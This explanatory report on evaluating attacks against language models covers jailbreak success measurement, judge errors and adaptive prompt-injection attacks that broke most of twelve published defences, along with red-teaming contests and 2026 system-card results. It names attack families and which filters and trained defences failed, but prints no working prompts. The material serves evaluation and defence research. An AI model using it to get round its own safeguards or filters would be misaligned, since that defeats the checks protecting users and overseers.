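A judge's missed successes can offset its false ones in an average over single attempts. They don't offset each other this way in union coverage, because one false success is enough to count a request as broken, while a missed success changes the result only if the judge also misses every other success on that request. If its misses are independent, a judge that misses 20% of real successes would miss three successes on the same request less than 1% of the time.

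The 45% figure depends on the judge's errors being independent. But a judge that misreads one kind of reply will probably misread it again, and if its errors fall mostly on a few requests, union coverage rises much less. Nguyen and colleagues give a similar example, with a 1% error rate and 50 attempts, as an illustration and not as an estimate for any real judge.

Real judges can be much worse than these examples. *JailMeter* (2026) tested one published judge that caught 98.6% of successful jailbreaks, but only 29.1% of the replies it flagged were successes, because it tended to accept any reply that sounded cooperative. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) reports a blind check of replies from one small model, in which 14% of the replies one judge flagged as successes were harmful, compared with 79% for another judge. After 10,000 attempts per request, the looser judge had marked all 400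 requests as broken.

### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters when the attacks stay the same. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 requests from AdvBench, and scored the results in three ways.

Keyword matching counts a reply as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. A trained classifier gives each reply a risk score, after a separate model has picked which reply it sees. The third judge is a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which follows the published instructions of a scoring system called StrongREJECT. It gives refusals a score of zero and rates other replies from 1 to 5 for how specific (s) and how convincing (c) they are. The final score is

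(s + c − 2) / 8,

and anything above 0.5 counts as a success. Ratings of 3 and 3 give exactly 0.5 and fail, while 4 and 3 give 0.625 and pass.

The table shows five of the eight attacks, with success rates averaged over the three models.

| Attack | Replies per request | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
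| PAIR | Up to 9 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | Up to 25 | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (a fictional story) | 1 | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first among the eight attacks under two judges and last under the Qwen3 judge. The researchers read the 50 final replies from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, apparently because the model treated translation as the task. Those replies contained no refusal phrases, so keyword matching counted them as successful attacks.

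Neither the classifier nor the Qwen3 judge was consistently stricter. The classifier found a far higher success rate for translation than the Qwen3 judge did, but it found no successes for DeepInception, where the Qwen3 judge found 56 in 150. Some of these differences may come from different definitions of success, and some from how each procedure chose among several replies.

When a model is tested with several attackers, the choice of judge can change both the headline figure and which attacker produced it. On Llama 2, the highest success rate for a single attacker was 92% with keyword matching (translation), 60% with the classifier (PAIR), and 30% with the Qwen3 judge (DeepInception). Under the Qwen3 judge, the eight attackers' rates add up to 80%, so union coverage, the share of requests on which at least one attacker succeeds, is between 30% and 80%. Under keyword matching, it is at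 least 92%.

The study doesn't establish which judge was right. Nobody formally labelled the individual replies, and nobody had checked how accurately Qwen3-30B judges with these instructions. Qwen3-30B also wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack, which did best under the Qwen3 judge, and it guided PAIR's search. That overlap didn't obviously help PAIR, which scored lower under the Qwen3 judge than under the classifier. The three models are small, and the researchers ran the experiment once, with only 50 requests, and don't claim statistical significance. A gap between 96.0% and 2.7% is too large to be chance, but many of the smaller gaps could be.

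### Changing only the attempts

In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues kept the Qwen3 judge but changed how many attempts two attacks could make on Vicuna. At first, DeepInception had one reply per request and succeeded on 32% of requests, while rewriting ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64%. They then gave DeepInception five replies and limited rewriting to one of these searches. DeepInception's success rate rose to 66% and rewriting's fell to 16%.

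A tester who saw only the original results would have called rewriting twice as effective. Much of its lead probably came from having five searches. If a single search succeeds 16% of the time on any request, five independent ones would succeed on

1 − 0.84^5 = 58%,

which is close to the 64% measured. DeepInception gained less from repetition than the same formula predicts, 66% instead of 85%, as one would expect if some requests are much harder than others.

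The new comparison isn't perfectly fair either. The rewriting attack lost starting points as well as replies, and it makes extra calls to rewrite its prompts and check for refusals. The experiment shows that the ranking depends on the budget and how the attacker uses it, but it doesn't show which attack is better in general.

### Repeating a request without a jailbreak

In the third experiment, the researchers used no jailbreak and sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times in its original wording. They left the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, at 0.8, the default in the program they used to run the model. The success rate had been zero under all three judges with one reply per unmodified request. With 100 replies, it was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the Qwen3 judge.

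Some of that rise was false, because some replies were incoherent and just happened to include words from the request. One of the researchers read the replies and estimated that 42% of requests had at least one real success, but the estimate is informal and not based on written criteria.

Even 42% is higher than the 30% that the best of the eight attacks achieved on Llama 2 under the Qwen3 judge. A tester who gave an ensemble 100 attempts and compared the result with a single plain request would therefore credit the attackers with successes that repetition alone might have produced. The comparison doesn't show that the attacks are useless, because they had between one and 25 replies per request.

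Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers unlikely without ruling them out. They treat this as a hypothesis because some of the extra successes could be incoherent text that the judge wrongly counted. Either way, one refusal is weak evidence that a model will refuse the next time.

A jailbreak prompt's success can also vary from one reply to the next. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) applied 33 jailbreak methods to each of 313 harmful requests and collected ten replies to every prompt from 20 open-weight models. A judge scored each reply from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful). Most prompts got the same score all ten times, but nearly one in five got scores ranging from 0 to 1, and about a quarter got scores that varied by at least 0.75.

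A tester who collects one reply per prompt will miss many prompts that sometimes work. Angell and colleagues report each prompt's average score, which indicates how reliably the jailbreak works, and its highest score, which indicates the worst result from ten tries. A single judging error can distort the highest score more than the average.

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of success rates meaningful. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and they must measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity).

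Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison between GCG and Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies the settings used to generate replies. It reported success rates on a Llama 2 model of 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation. But GCG's figure came from one reply per request, while Generation Exploitation collected eight replies under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model selected the best. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed about 98% of the time over 392 replies. A fairer test would have also given GCG 392 tries, using the different prompts it produces as it runs.

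In the control, which repeated each setting 49 times, the success rate for a single reply stayed around 20% under nearly all settings, except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 replies rose with temperature. Repetition adds little when the same requests succeed every time, but higher temperatures gave a small chance of success to many requests that previously had practically none, so more of them succeeded at least once.

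A large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods allowed each method about 50 attempts per request but gave the unmodified requests only one. When the same 160 requests were sent to Llama 2-7B 50 times each without a jailbreak, at least one attempt succeeded on 83% of them. In the original comparison, the best method scored 88% and most of the others scored below 60%. The two tests used different judges, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The repeated requests also ran at a very high temperature of 2.0, and incoherent replies may have inflated the 83%. The result is still a strong reason to doubt the claimed effectiveness of any attack that hasn't been compared with simple repetition.

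The requests themselves can make a rate fail the validity condition. The 160 requests were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, but some were innocent, such as one asking for tips on adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one would clearly violate the policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. A model that answers such requests isn't necessarily unsafe, so an ensemble's success on them isn't evidence that it has found a weakness.

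The judge can also spoil a comparison, even if the tester uses the same one throughout. For single replies, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate)).

In the paper's hypothetical example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On system A, it catches 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so it reports

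0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46%.

On system B, the judge catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 30% of failed ones, so the measured success rate is 60%. B looks much less safe than A, though they are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both.

Claude 2.1 had a style of safe response that two judges often mislabeled as harmful, an error they rarely made on other models. In another test, a rule-based judge put one attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%, reversing the order.

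Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to check the judge separately for each target and each attack. This matters especially for an ensemble because its attackers are supposed to differ, and a judge that is accurate on replies to persuasive prompts may be very inaccurate on replies to translated ones.

### A control with the same number of attempts

The simplest remedy is to give the unmodified request as many attempts as the attackers had. Nguyen and colleagues recommend doing this with the same settings as the attack, in addition to testing the usual single reply. Their own eight attacks together collected at most 47 replies per request, so the matching control for union coverage would be 47 replies to each unmodified request.

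That control tests whether jailbreaks help at all. To find out whether using different attackers helps, the tester also needs a control in which the best single attacker gets as many attempts as the whole ensemble. The study of PAIR's settings lacked this control. The tester should choose the best attacker using a separate set of requests, because the one that did best on the test set may have been partly lucky.

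Subtracting a control cancels judging errors only if the judge makes them equally often in the control and under attack. For Llama 2, keyword matching gave a success rate of 0% for single replies to plain requests and 92% for translation, so subtracting the control would have removed almost none of the judging error in the translation result.

### Checking the successes that decide the union

People can check a judge's verdicts, but reading every reply from a large ensemble would take a very long time. Union coverage reduces this work because each request needs only one confirmed success. A reviewer can start with the clearest flagged reply for a request and stop after confirming one success.

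The judge's most important verdicts are those on requests that only one attacker broke. In the example with three imaginary attackers, union coverage was 70%, and five of the seven broken requests were broken by only one attacker. If the judge was wrong about attacker C's only success, coverage drops to 60%. A single wrong verdict on either of the two requests that both A and B broke would not change coverage. For bijection learning on Llama-3.1-8B, the 36 settings recorded 97 successes in total, so a reviewer could have checked the whole 43% union by reading at most 97 flagged results.

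This kind of review removes false successes but can't find real ones that the judge missed. Someone also has to read a sample of the unflagged replies to find those. Reviewers need a written definition of success too, because the same reply could count as a success in one study and a failure in another. *JailMeter* required a complete answer, while *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counted partial compliance as harmful, even if the information was wrong.

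*A Coin Flip for Safety* compares judges with more than 6,000 human labels and shows that human review can change which attack looks strongest. In one case, Best-of-N, which tried up to 10,000 random variations of a request, had the highest reported success rate. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people considered harmful. This correction may be too harsh on an attack that produces several flagged replies for the same request, since the attack succeeds if even one of them is harmful.

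The researchers suggest collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. If 30% of flagged replies are real successes and the judge's errors are independent, five flagged replies give an 83% chance of at least one real success, compared with 30% for a single reply. The gain is smaller if the judge keeps misreading the same request.

In a balanced sample of these labelled replies, the judges did little better than chance. They probably do better in ordinary use, because people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample left out most of the easy refusals, which most judges get right.

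### Separating the final judge from the search

Many attackers use a judge while they search for jailbreaks. PAIR uses one to decide which prompts to improve, and other programs train directly on a judge's scores. Such an attacker may learn to elicit replies that the judge wrongly marks as harmful. If the same judge then decides the final result, it will count those replies as successful jailbreaks. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a separate final judge where possible.

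In the earlier example, the judge wrongly flagged at least one of 30 failed attempts on 45% of requests. Suppose the attacker stops at the first flagged reply and passes it to a second judge. If the second judge also wrongly flags 2% of failed attempts, independently of the first, the false success rate falls to 0.45 × 0.02, or about 1%. But judges tend to make the same mistakes. If the second judge accepts half of the first one's errors, the rate is still about 23%.

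*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that when all the other judges got a reply wrong, the remaining judge was usually wrong too, and that near-unanimous verdicts were in some cases consistently wrong. A panel of judges therefore can't replace human labels. Stopping at the first flagged reply is also a problem, because a false alarm ends a search that might have found a real jailbreak on the next attempt.

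Asking the same judge repeatedly can filter out random errors but not consistent ones. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) found that requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered attack success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when the randomness was removed from the judge's answers. The samples were small, and in one set of ten prompts a single changed verdict moved the rate by ten points. The stricter rule also rejects real successes, because a judge that recognizes a harmful reply 95% of the time would do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time. Setting the judge's temperature to zero removes most of the noise with fewer calls, but it doesn't correct consistent errors either.

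Another approach is to change the judge's task. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) show a model only the reply and have it infer the request. They also generate five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different. The model then compares its reconstruction with each decoy and chooses whichever matches the original request, or neither. The attack counts as a success only if the reconstruction wins most of the comparisons. For example, if the request was for an advertisement encouraging children to eat laundry detergent, a warning about the dangers of detergent wouldn't count as a success, although keyword matching would accept it.

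With an ordinary judging prompt, one attack's success rate ranged from 6% to 88% depending only on which of three models served as judge. The reconstruction method narrowed that range to 12 points. On average, it also came closer to human labels than the other judges tested, though these didn't include classifiers trained for the task. However, Davis and colleagues designed the method to avoid false successes, and it misses real jailbreaks when a harmful reply contains too little detail to reconstruct the request. Its rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, and when a rate is low, someone still needs to check the replies the method rejected.

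## Twelve defences tested by attackers who adapted to them

A tester with a good judge and a fair budget can still overrate a defence if its builders knew which attacks it would face and adjusted it until those attacks failed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested how far this had distorted published results. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve language model defences with methods adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

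Only two of the twelve are defences against jailbreaks. The other ten protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in data that a model reads, such as an email or a web page. A model should refuse a user who attempts a jailbreak, but the user is the victim of a prompt injection, so the model should finish the user's task and ignore the hidden instructions. Injections are also easier to score, because a program can often check whether the model did what the attacker wanted, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

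### Four kinds of attacker

The team drew on four families of attacker:

- Gradient attackers use the model's internals to estimate which changes to a prompt would help.
- Reinforcement-learning attackers train a language model to write prompts and reward it for the ones that come closest to success.
- Search attackers keep a pool of prompts and have a language model vary the most promising.
- Human attackers were entrants in an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

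The defences also fall into four types. Prompting defences add instructions or markers to the prompt, and training defences fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. Filters are separate models that screen text for attacks. Secret-knowledge defences run a hidden check that an injection should disturb. The table gives the results for the automated attackers.

| Defence | Type | Threat | Attacker | Success rate |
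|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | Injection | Search | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | Injection | Search | Over 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | Jailbreak | Reinforcement learning, gradient | 98%, 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Jailbreak | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Injection | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Injection | Search | 96% |
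| Protect AI | Filter | Injection | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Injection | Search | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Injection | Search | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Injection | Search | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | Injection | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | Injection | Search | 95% |

These figures are not a ranking of the defences, because Nasr and colleagues picked the attacker they expected to work best on each defence instead of running every attacker on every defence. They also mostly kept each defence's original benchmark, and the benchmarks set very different goals. An attack on StruQ succeeded if the model printed a particular phrase, while an attack on PIGuard had to make an AI agent carry out an unwanted task.

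The eight defences attacked by search allow a rougher comparison, because the same program attacked them all on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles things like email and calendars. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, AgentDojo's standard fixed attack succeeded 30% of the time and search succeeded 100% of the time. Adding the PIGuard defence reduced the fixed attack's success rate to zero, but search still succeeded 71% of the time. PIGuard also lowered search's success rate on the other three models, to between 49% and 64%. However, it cut the share of ordinary tasks that the Gemini agent completed from 74% to 39%.

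Attack success also depends on the model behind the defence. With Spotlighting, search succeeded 99% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 47% on GPT-5 Mini. Without a defence, search succeeded on GPT-5 Mini 75% of the time, but the fixed attack never did, so the fixed attack couldn't have shown whether any defence helped that model.

### How much of the gain came from adapting

The fixed attack on AgentDojo was one ready-made template, while the search attack could make up to 800 queries and adapt to the results. The gap between them therefore combines the effects of adapting and making more attempts. The paper has no control in which a fixed attacker gets 800 varied attempts.

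One result isolates the effect of knowing how a defence works. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when it knew exactly how MELON worked. Knowing the design added 19 percentage points, but a general-purpose search that responded only to feedback succeeded in most cases without it.

A later paper on jailbreaks suggests that a larger ensemble of existing attackers might not have been enough. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) introduces IHO, an attacker that trains on the target's replies and doesn't have to be redesigned for each defence. The researchers compared it with seven other attackers on a Llama 3 model protected by Circuit Breakers, and allowed nearly all of them 512 replies per request. On the first 60 requests, the seven succeeded on 0%,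 0%, 0%, 5%, 5%, 13% and 32%. Those rates add up to 55%, so the seven attackers' union coverage can't be higher than that, while IHO alone reached 62%.

IHO had some advantages in that test because it had trained on the same requests and on scores from the same judge. On 40 requests it hadn't seen, it reached 72%, about the most the other seven attackers could have covered together if no two had succeeded on the same request. A researcher who read a sample of the replies flagged as successes found enough errors to lower IHO's estimated rate on Circuit Breakers considerably. The results are still fairly good evidence that adding more existing attackers can't always replace one that adapts well.

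### One search program against hundreds of people

Nasr and colleagues also compared the search program with the contest entrants on 29 scenarios, which paired defences with different models. The program succeeded in 20 of them (69%), and at least one entrant succeeded in each of the 29. The human figure counts a success by anyone in a large and varied group, while the program's figure comes from a single run, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether a person is a better attacker than the program.

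Only three people attempted every scenario. The best succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, about two scenarios more than search did, and the other two people did worse than search.

Repeating the search might have closed much of the gap. If each run independently had a 69% chance of success in every scenario, two runs would cover 90% of the scenarios and four would cover 99%, but coverage would stay at 69% if every run failed in the same nine scenarios. The researchers saw large differences between runs and expect repetition to help a lot, but they didn't test it.

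A fair comparison would set the combined results of a group of people against those of a group of automated attackers, with the same total number of attempts per group on each scenario. The password study came closer when it compared professionals with four guessing methods combined. Comparing individuals would require each person to make the same number of attempts on each scenario, but contest entrants made as many as they liked. Both sides would also need the same information and goal. The search program received the filters' confidence scores, while the people didn't know whether a defence was present. The contest also rewarded short prompts and required the agent to finish the user's own task, which the search attack could ignore. An attempt takes a person far longer than it takes a program, so the comparison should also report hours and money.

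The 100% figure counts a defence as broken if anybody eventually succeeded, so it also hides what may be large differences in how hard the defences are to break. In one contest challenge, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. In another, submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). These results are weak evidence about either defence, because each challenge used a single task and attackers put more effort into some challenges than others.

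Larger contests have the same problem with uneven effort. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They broke every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are shares of attempts, so they can't be compared with the 69% and 100% above, which are shares of scenarios. A few skilled entrants disproportionately influenced the results. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts until the end, so there was no sign that people were running out of ways to succeed, though they could reuse methods that had already worked.

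Injection results may not apply to jailbreaks. In an earlier contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Attacks that came directly from the user succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 27.1% for attacks hidden in outside data.

### A smaller gap in a partial replication

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, retested seven of the twelve defences with six adaptive attacks on two small models. They also found that tests with fixed attacks overstated robustness, but by much less than the twelve-defence study had found. On Qwen3-4B, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the strongest adaptive attack. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was only 11.5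 percentage points.

The gap may be smaller here partly because this team compared adaptive attacks with the best of several fixed attacks, which is harder to beat than a single template. The choice of cases probably widened the gap, since the adaptive attacks ran on 40 cases selected as vulnerable, while the fixed ones ran on 420. The target models were also different, so the smaller gap doesn't contradict the original result, but it does suggest that the jump from near zero to above 90% does not occur with every model and every adaptive attacker.

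The team attributes the failures to overfitting. Many defences learn what known injections look like, so an attacker can get past them by changing the wording and keeping the same goal. Training against a strong attacker doesn't necessarily solve this, because an attacker rewarded only for success tends to reuse whatever works. The defence then learns to stop only a narrow range of attacks, much as HarmBench's model did after training against GCG.

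Their own defence, RETA, trains on varied attacks and checks whether each action serves the user's task. None of the six attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time, and the averages were 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models. If all six ran on the same cases and never succeeded on the same one, union coverage would be 17.5% and 22.5%. RETA's builders ran these tests themselves, and self-testing proved unreliable for image defences.

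The result for Circuit Breakers has more independent support. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites work by Schwinn and Geisler, who reached 100% success on both released models after making three changes to an attack from the original evaluation. Their attack altered the model's internal representation of the prompt, which users can't do by typing text. IHO needed only ordinary access and had lower success rates, so the 100% figures don't apply to every threat model.

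### Defences that held up

Anthropic has tested a jailbreak defence against human attackers for much longer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. People spent over 1,700 hours attacking the final system. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which in this test meant a single method that gets answers to all eight target questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

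The team measured how often people found serious weaknesses, defined as attacks that got harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions. People found 13 in 695,000 queries to an older system (0.019 per thousand) and two in 226,000 queries to a redesigned one (0.009 per thousand). The redesign may well be better, but the counts are so small that a result at least this favorable to it would occur about a quarter of the time if both systems were equally weak.

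Participants in the company's bounty program also failed to find a universal jailbreak for a cheaper version of the redesigned system. Experts outside the program later found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. The 569,000 queries from the first group of attackers had not shown what a different group could do.

Other defences limit what an attack can achieve instead of trying to recognize it. Progent checks each action an agent tries to take against a set of permissions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) found that Progent cut the success rate of a fixed attack on a small model from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they wrote specifically for Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, though they acknowledge that this may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Progent also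 reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under the fixed attack from 45% to 27%.

*AutoDojo* (2026), an automated adaptive benchmark, restored attack success against most of the defences that had stopped a fixed attack. Its attacks were generally more effective against defences that relied on a trained model at run time. In a few cases, mainly against defences that were already weak, they did worse than the fixed attack. An adaptive attacker can therefore be a very good addition to an ensemble, but it is a poor replacement for the fixed attackers.

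*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports over 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check written in ordinary program code and applied to the model's replies let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging for protecting secrets, because a program can search for known text. It helps much less with jailbreaks, because nobody can list every harmful answer in advance.

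Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make an agent commit to a plan before it reads untrusted data, because attacks on them would certainly have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. Such defences suit only some tasks and make agents less useful. Still, the failure of all twelve defences partly reflects which ones the team chose to test.

### Adaptive tests that others can repeat

The main objection to the twelve-defence study is that few others could repeat it. The IHO paper says the attacks needed manual work for each defence, huge amounts of computation and access to private models. This makes two teams' results hard to compare, as with image classifiers. Language models have no equivalent of AutoAttack, and the IHO researchers offer their attacker as a step toward one.

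A test can be both adaptive and repeatable to some extent. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li fix 21 scenarios, the attacking models and the scoring, but let the attackers change their approach after each reply. When the researchers counted only the first turn, attack success rates were between 0% and 1%, so a single-turn test would have made the targets look almost invulnerable.

The IHO team plans to release its code and trained attackers, so builders can then tune their defences against them, as they can with AutoAttack. IHO also isn't always the strongest attacker. On one undefended model, it succeeded on 87% of requests and a rival on 92%. Nasr and colleagues warn builders against treating any automated attack as a test to pass, and recommend making defences easy for other people to attack.

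Dziemian and colleagues plan to update their test through quarterly contests with new scenarios and current models. That should make overfitting harder, but a change in the success rate between contests could come from the models, the scenarios or the people who entered.

### Asking how much an attack costs

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computation. They tested whether each defence could be broken and chose not to measure how hard it was to break. Cryptographers make a similar assumption, but breaking a good cipher takes more computation than anyone has. In the team's view, a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of graphics chips doesn't offer comparable security.

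This is a sensible way to test a claim that a defence is robust, but it is less useful to a company deciding whether a defence is worth having. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries without a defence and 46 with PIGuard, so PIGuard was a trivial obstacle. A defence that raised the figure to 13 million would be valuable even if every attack eventually succeeded.

*TRACE* (2026) measures the attacker's effort per success by dividing the average budget used per request by the attack success rate. If an attacker uses an average of 20 queries per request on an undefended model and succeeds on 80% of requests, each success takes 20 / 0.8 = 25 queries. If a defence raises the average to 60 queries and lowers the success rate to 20%, each success takes 60 / 0.2 = 300 queries, twelve times as many.

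However, an attacker who used 240 queries per request and succeeded on 80% of requests would also need 300 queries per success, although the first defence protects four times as many requests. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a score that gives less credit to successes that took more queries, which similarly combines how often attacks succeed with how many queries they take. Nguyen and colleagues prefer to report such quantities separately and to plot the share of requests broken at each query budget. That plot would show the difference between the two defences.

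Dollar costs are easier to understand but depend just as heavily on the attacker. *AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that finding a universal jailbreak by randomly combining known techniques would cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on more than 75% of requests in at least one field, such as cyberattacks. The testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only a minimum cost for their own method. They did not test attackers that adapt to the target.

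When experts chose the combinations, 385 of 500 were universal on Grok 4.5, compared with 63 of 1,000 random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 231 of 500 and 18 of 1,000. The experts mostly had more success in areas where random search had already found weaknesses, so random search was a good guide to where the models were weak but a poor one to how often a skilled attacker would succeed. The dollar figures don't account for that skill, or for the fact that a second attacker can copy a published jailbreak for almost nothing. The price one attacker pays is therefore at best an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest successful attack.

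## What model developers and public testers report in 2026

Developers usually publish jailbreak results in a system card, which accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. Most readers can't rerun the tests, so they depend on what the developer discloses about the attackers, the budget and the judge.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers several kinds of jailbreak test on one model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) describes a simpler test with ready-made prompts. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers the work of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose experts measure how much effort they need to break a model. The MLCommons benchmark runs the same attackers on every model.

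In the table, "not stated" means that the developer's account of the test leaves the point out.

| Test | Attackers | Adapted to the target? | Attempts or time | What counted as success | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, fixed prompts | Language models that write jailbreaks | No, aimed at earlier GPT models | Prompts fixed in advance | Unsafe help; judge not stated | Mean refusal rate |
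| OpenAI, multi-turn | Attackers from internal red-teaming | Yes | n attempts | A reply that could help with harm; judge not stated | Worst case over n attempts |
| OpenAI, automated search | Known jailbreaks, variations and searches for new ones | Partly | About 200,000 GPU-hours for one part | For hacking, mainly working exploits on a benchmark | Verbal summary |
| OpenAI, private red teams | Four organizations using people and programs | Yes | Not stated | Help that policy forbids, with the model's abilities intact | Number of qualifying jailbreaks |
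| xAI, templates | Single-turn jailbreak templates | No | One message each | An answer to a request the model had refused | Response rate |
| UK AISI, expert search | Government red team | Yes | Minutes to hours | One method that works across many requests | Time to success |
| MLCommons | Eleven automated attackers | No | One prompt, one reply | Verdict of several language models, checked against people's | Mean over attackers and models |

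Tests with fixed prompts produce precise rates, while tests with the most capable attackers mostly produce a time, a count or a summary in words. None of these tests measures union coverage for a list of named attackers. OpenAI's multi-turn test comes closest, because the model fails if any of the n attempts succeeds.

### Fixed prompts and attackers that respond

In December 2025, OpenAI still tested GPT-5.2 by inserting known jailbreaks into harmful requests, using an adaptation of the academic test StrongREJECT. For Astra, it had language models write the prompts instead. One of these attackers was GPT-Red, an automated red-teaming program that OpenAI also uses in training. OpenAI instructed the attackers to jailbreak earlier GPT models, then tried the finished prompts on Astra.

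To check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist the attackers it trained against, OpenAI took half the prompts in each test from an attacker it had not used to generate training data.

xAI's test has a different safeguard. It measures whether a template makes the model answer requests it would previously have refused, so requests that the model answers anyway can't inflate the result. The bijection learning results would have been much easier to interpret with such a rule.

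In OpenAI's second test, the attackers hold a conversation with the model and change their approach based on its answers. Astra again did better than earlier models. OpenAI had also held these attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained against. This test gives better evidence of general resistance than the fixed prompts because the attackers could adjust to Astra's weaknesses.

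Both tests leave out the filters that protect the model in ordinary use, whereas the automated search and the private red teams attacked the model and its safeguards together.

### What a refusal rate of 91.5% supports

In a separate announcement, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. If every reply that wasn't a refusal counts as a successful attack, the success rate fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%.

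The figures support the claim that Astra resists these attacks much better than Sol, but they are weaker evidence that it is five times harder to jailbreak in general. The system card's fixed prompts came from attackers trying to beat earlier models, and OpenAI says the older models' lower scores were to be expected. If the 91.5% comes from the same kind of prompts, the comparison is biased against Sol.

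This kind of selection can create a large measured gap between two equally resistant models. Suppose each fails on a random 10% of prompts. A tester who keeps only the prompts that worked on the first model will measure a 100% success rate on that model and 10% on the second. Keeping only the prompts that worked on the second would reverse the result.

The 91.5% also doesn't give the best attacker's success rate. If half the prompts came from each of two attackers and all the successes came from one of them, that attacker would have succeeded 17% of the time and the other never:

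(17% + 0%) / 2 = 8.5%.

A buyer also cannot use the figure to rank Astra against Grok 4.20, because xAI tested Grok 4.20 with different attacks. xAI says the model refuses almost all harmful requests in chat, even under attack.

The announcement doesn't prove that Astra will usually withstand a persistent attacker either. But an attacker would also have to get past the public version's filters, so the real success rate could be lower than in the test.

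### Success within k attempts

OpenAI's card also reports a prompt injection test by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from its contests and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against Sol.

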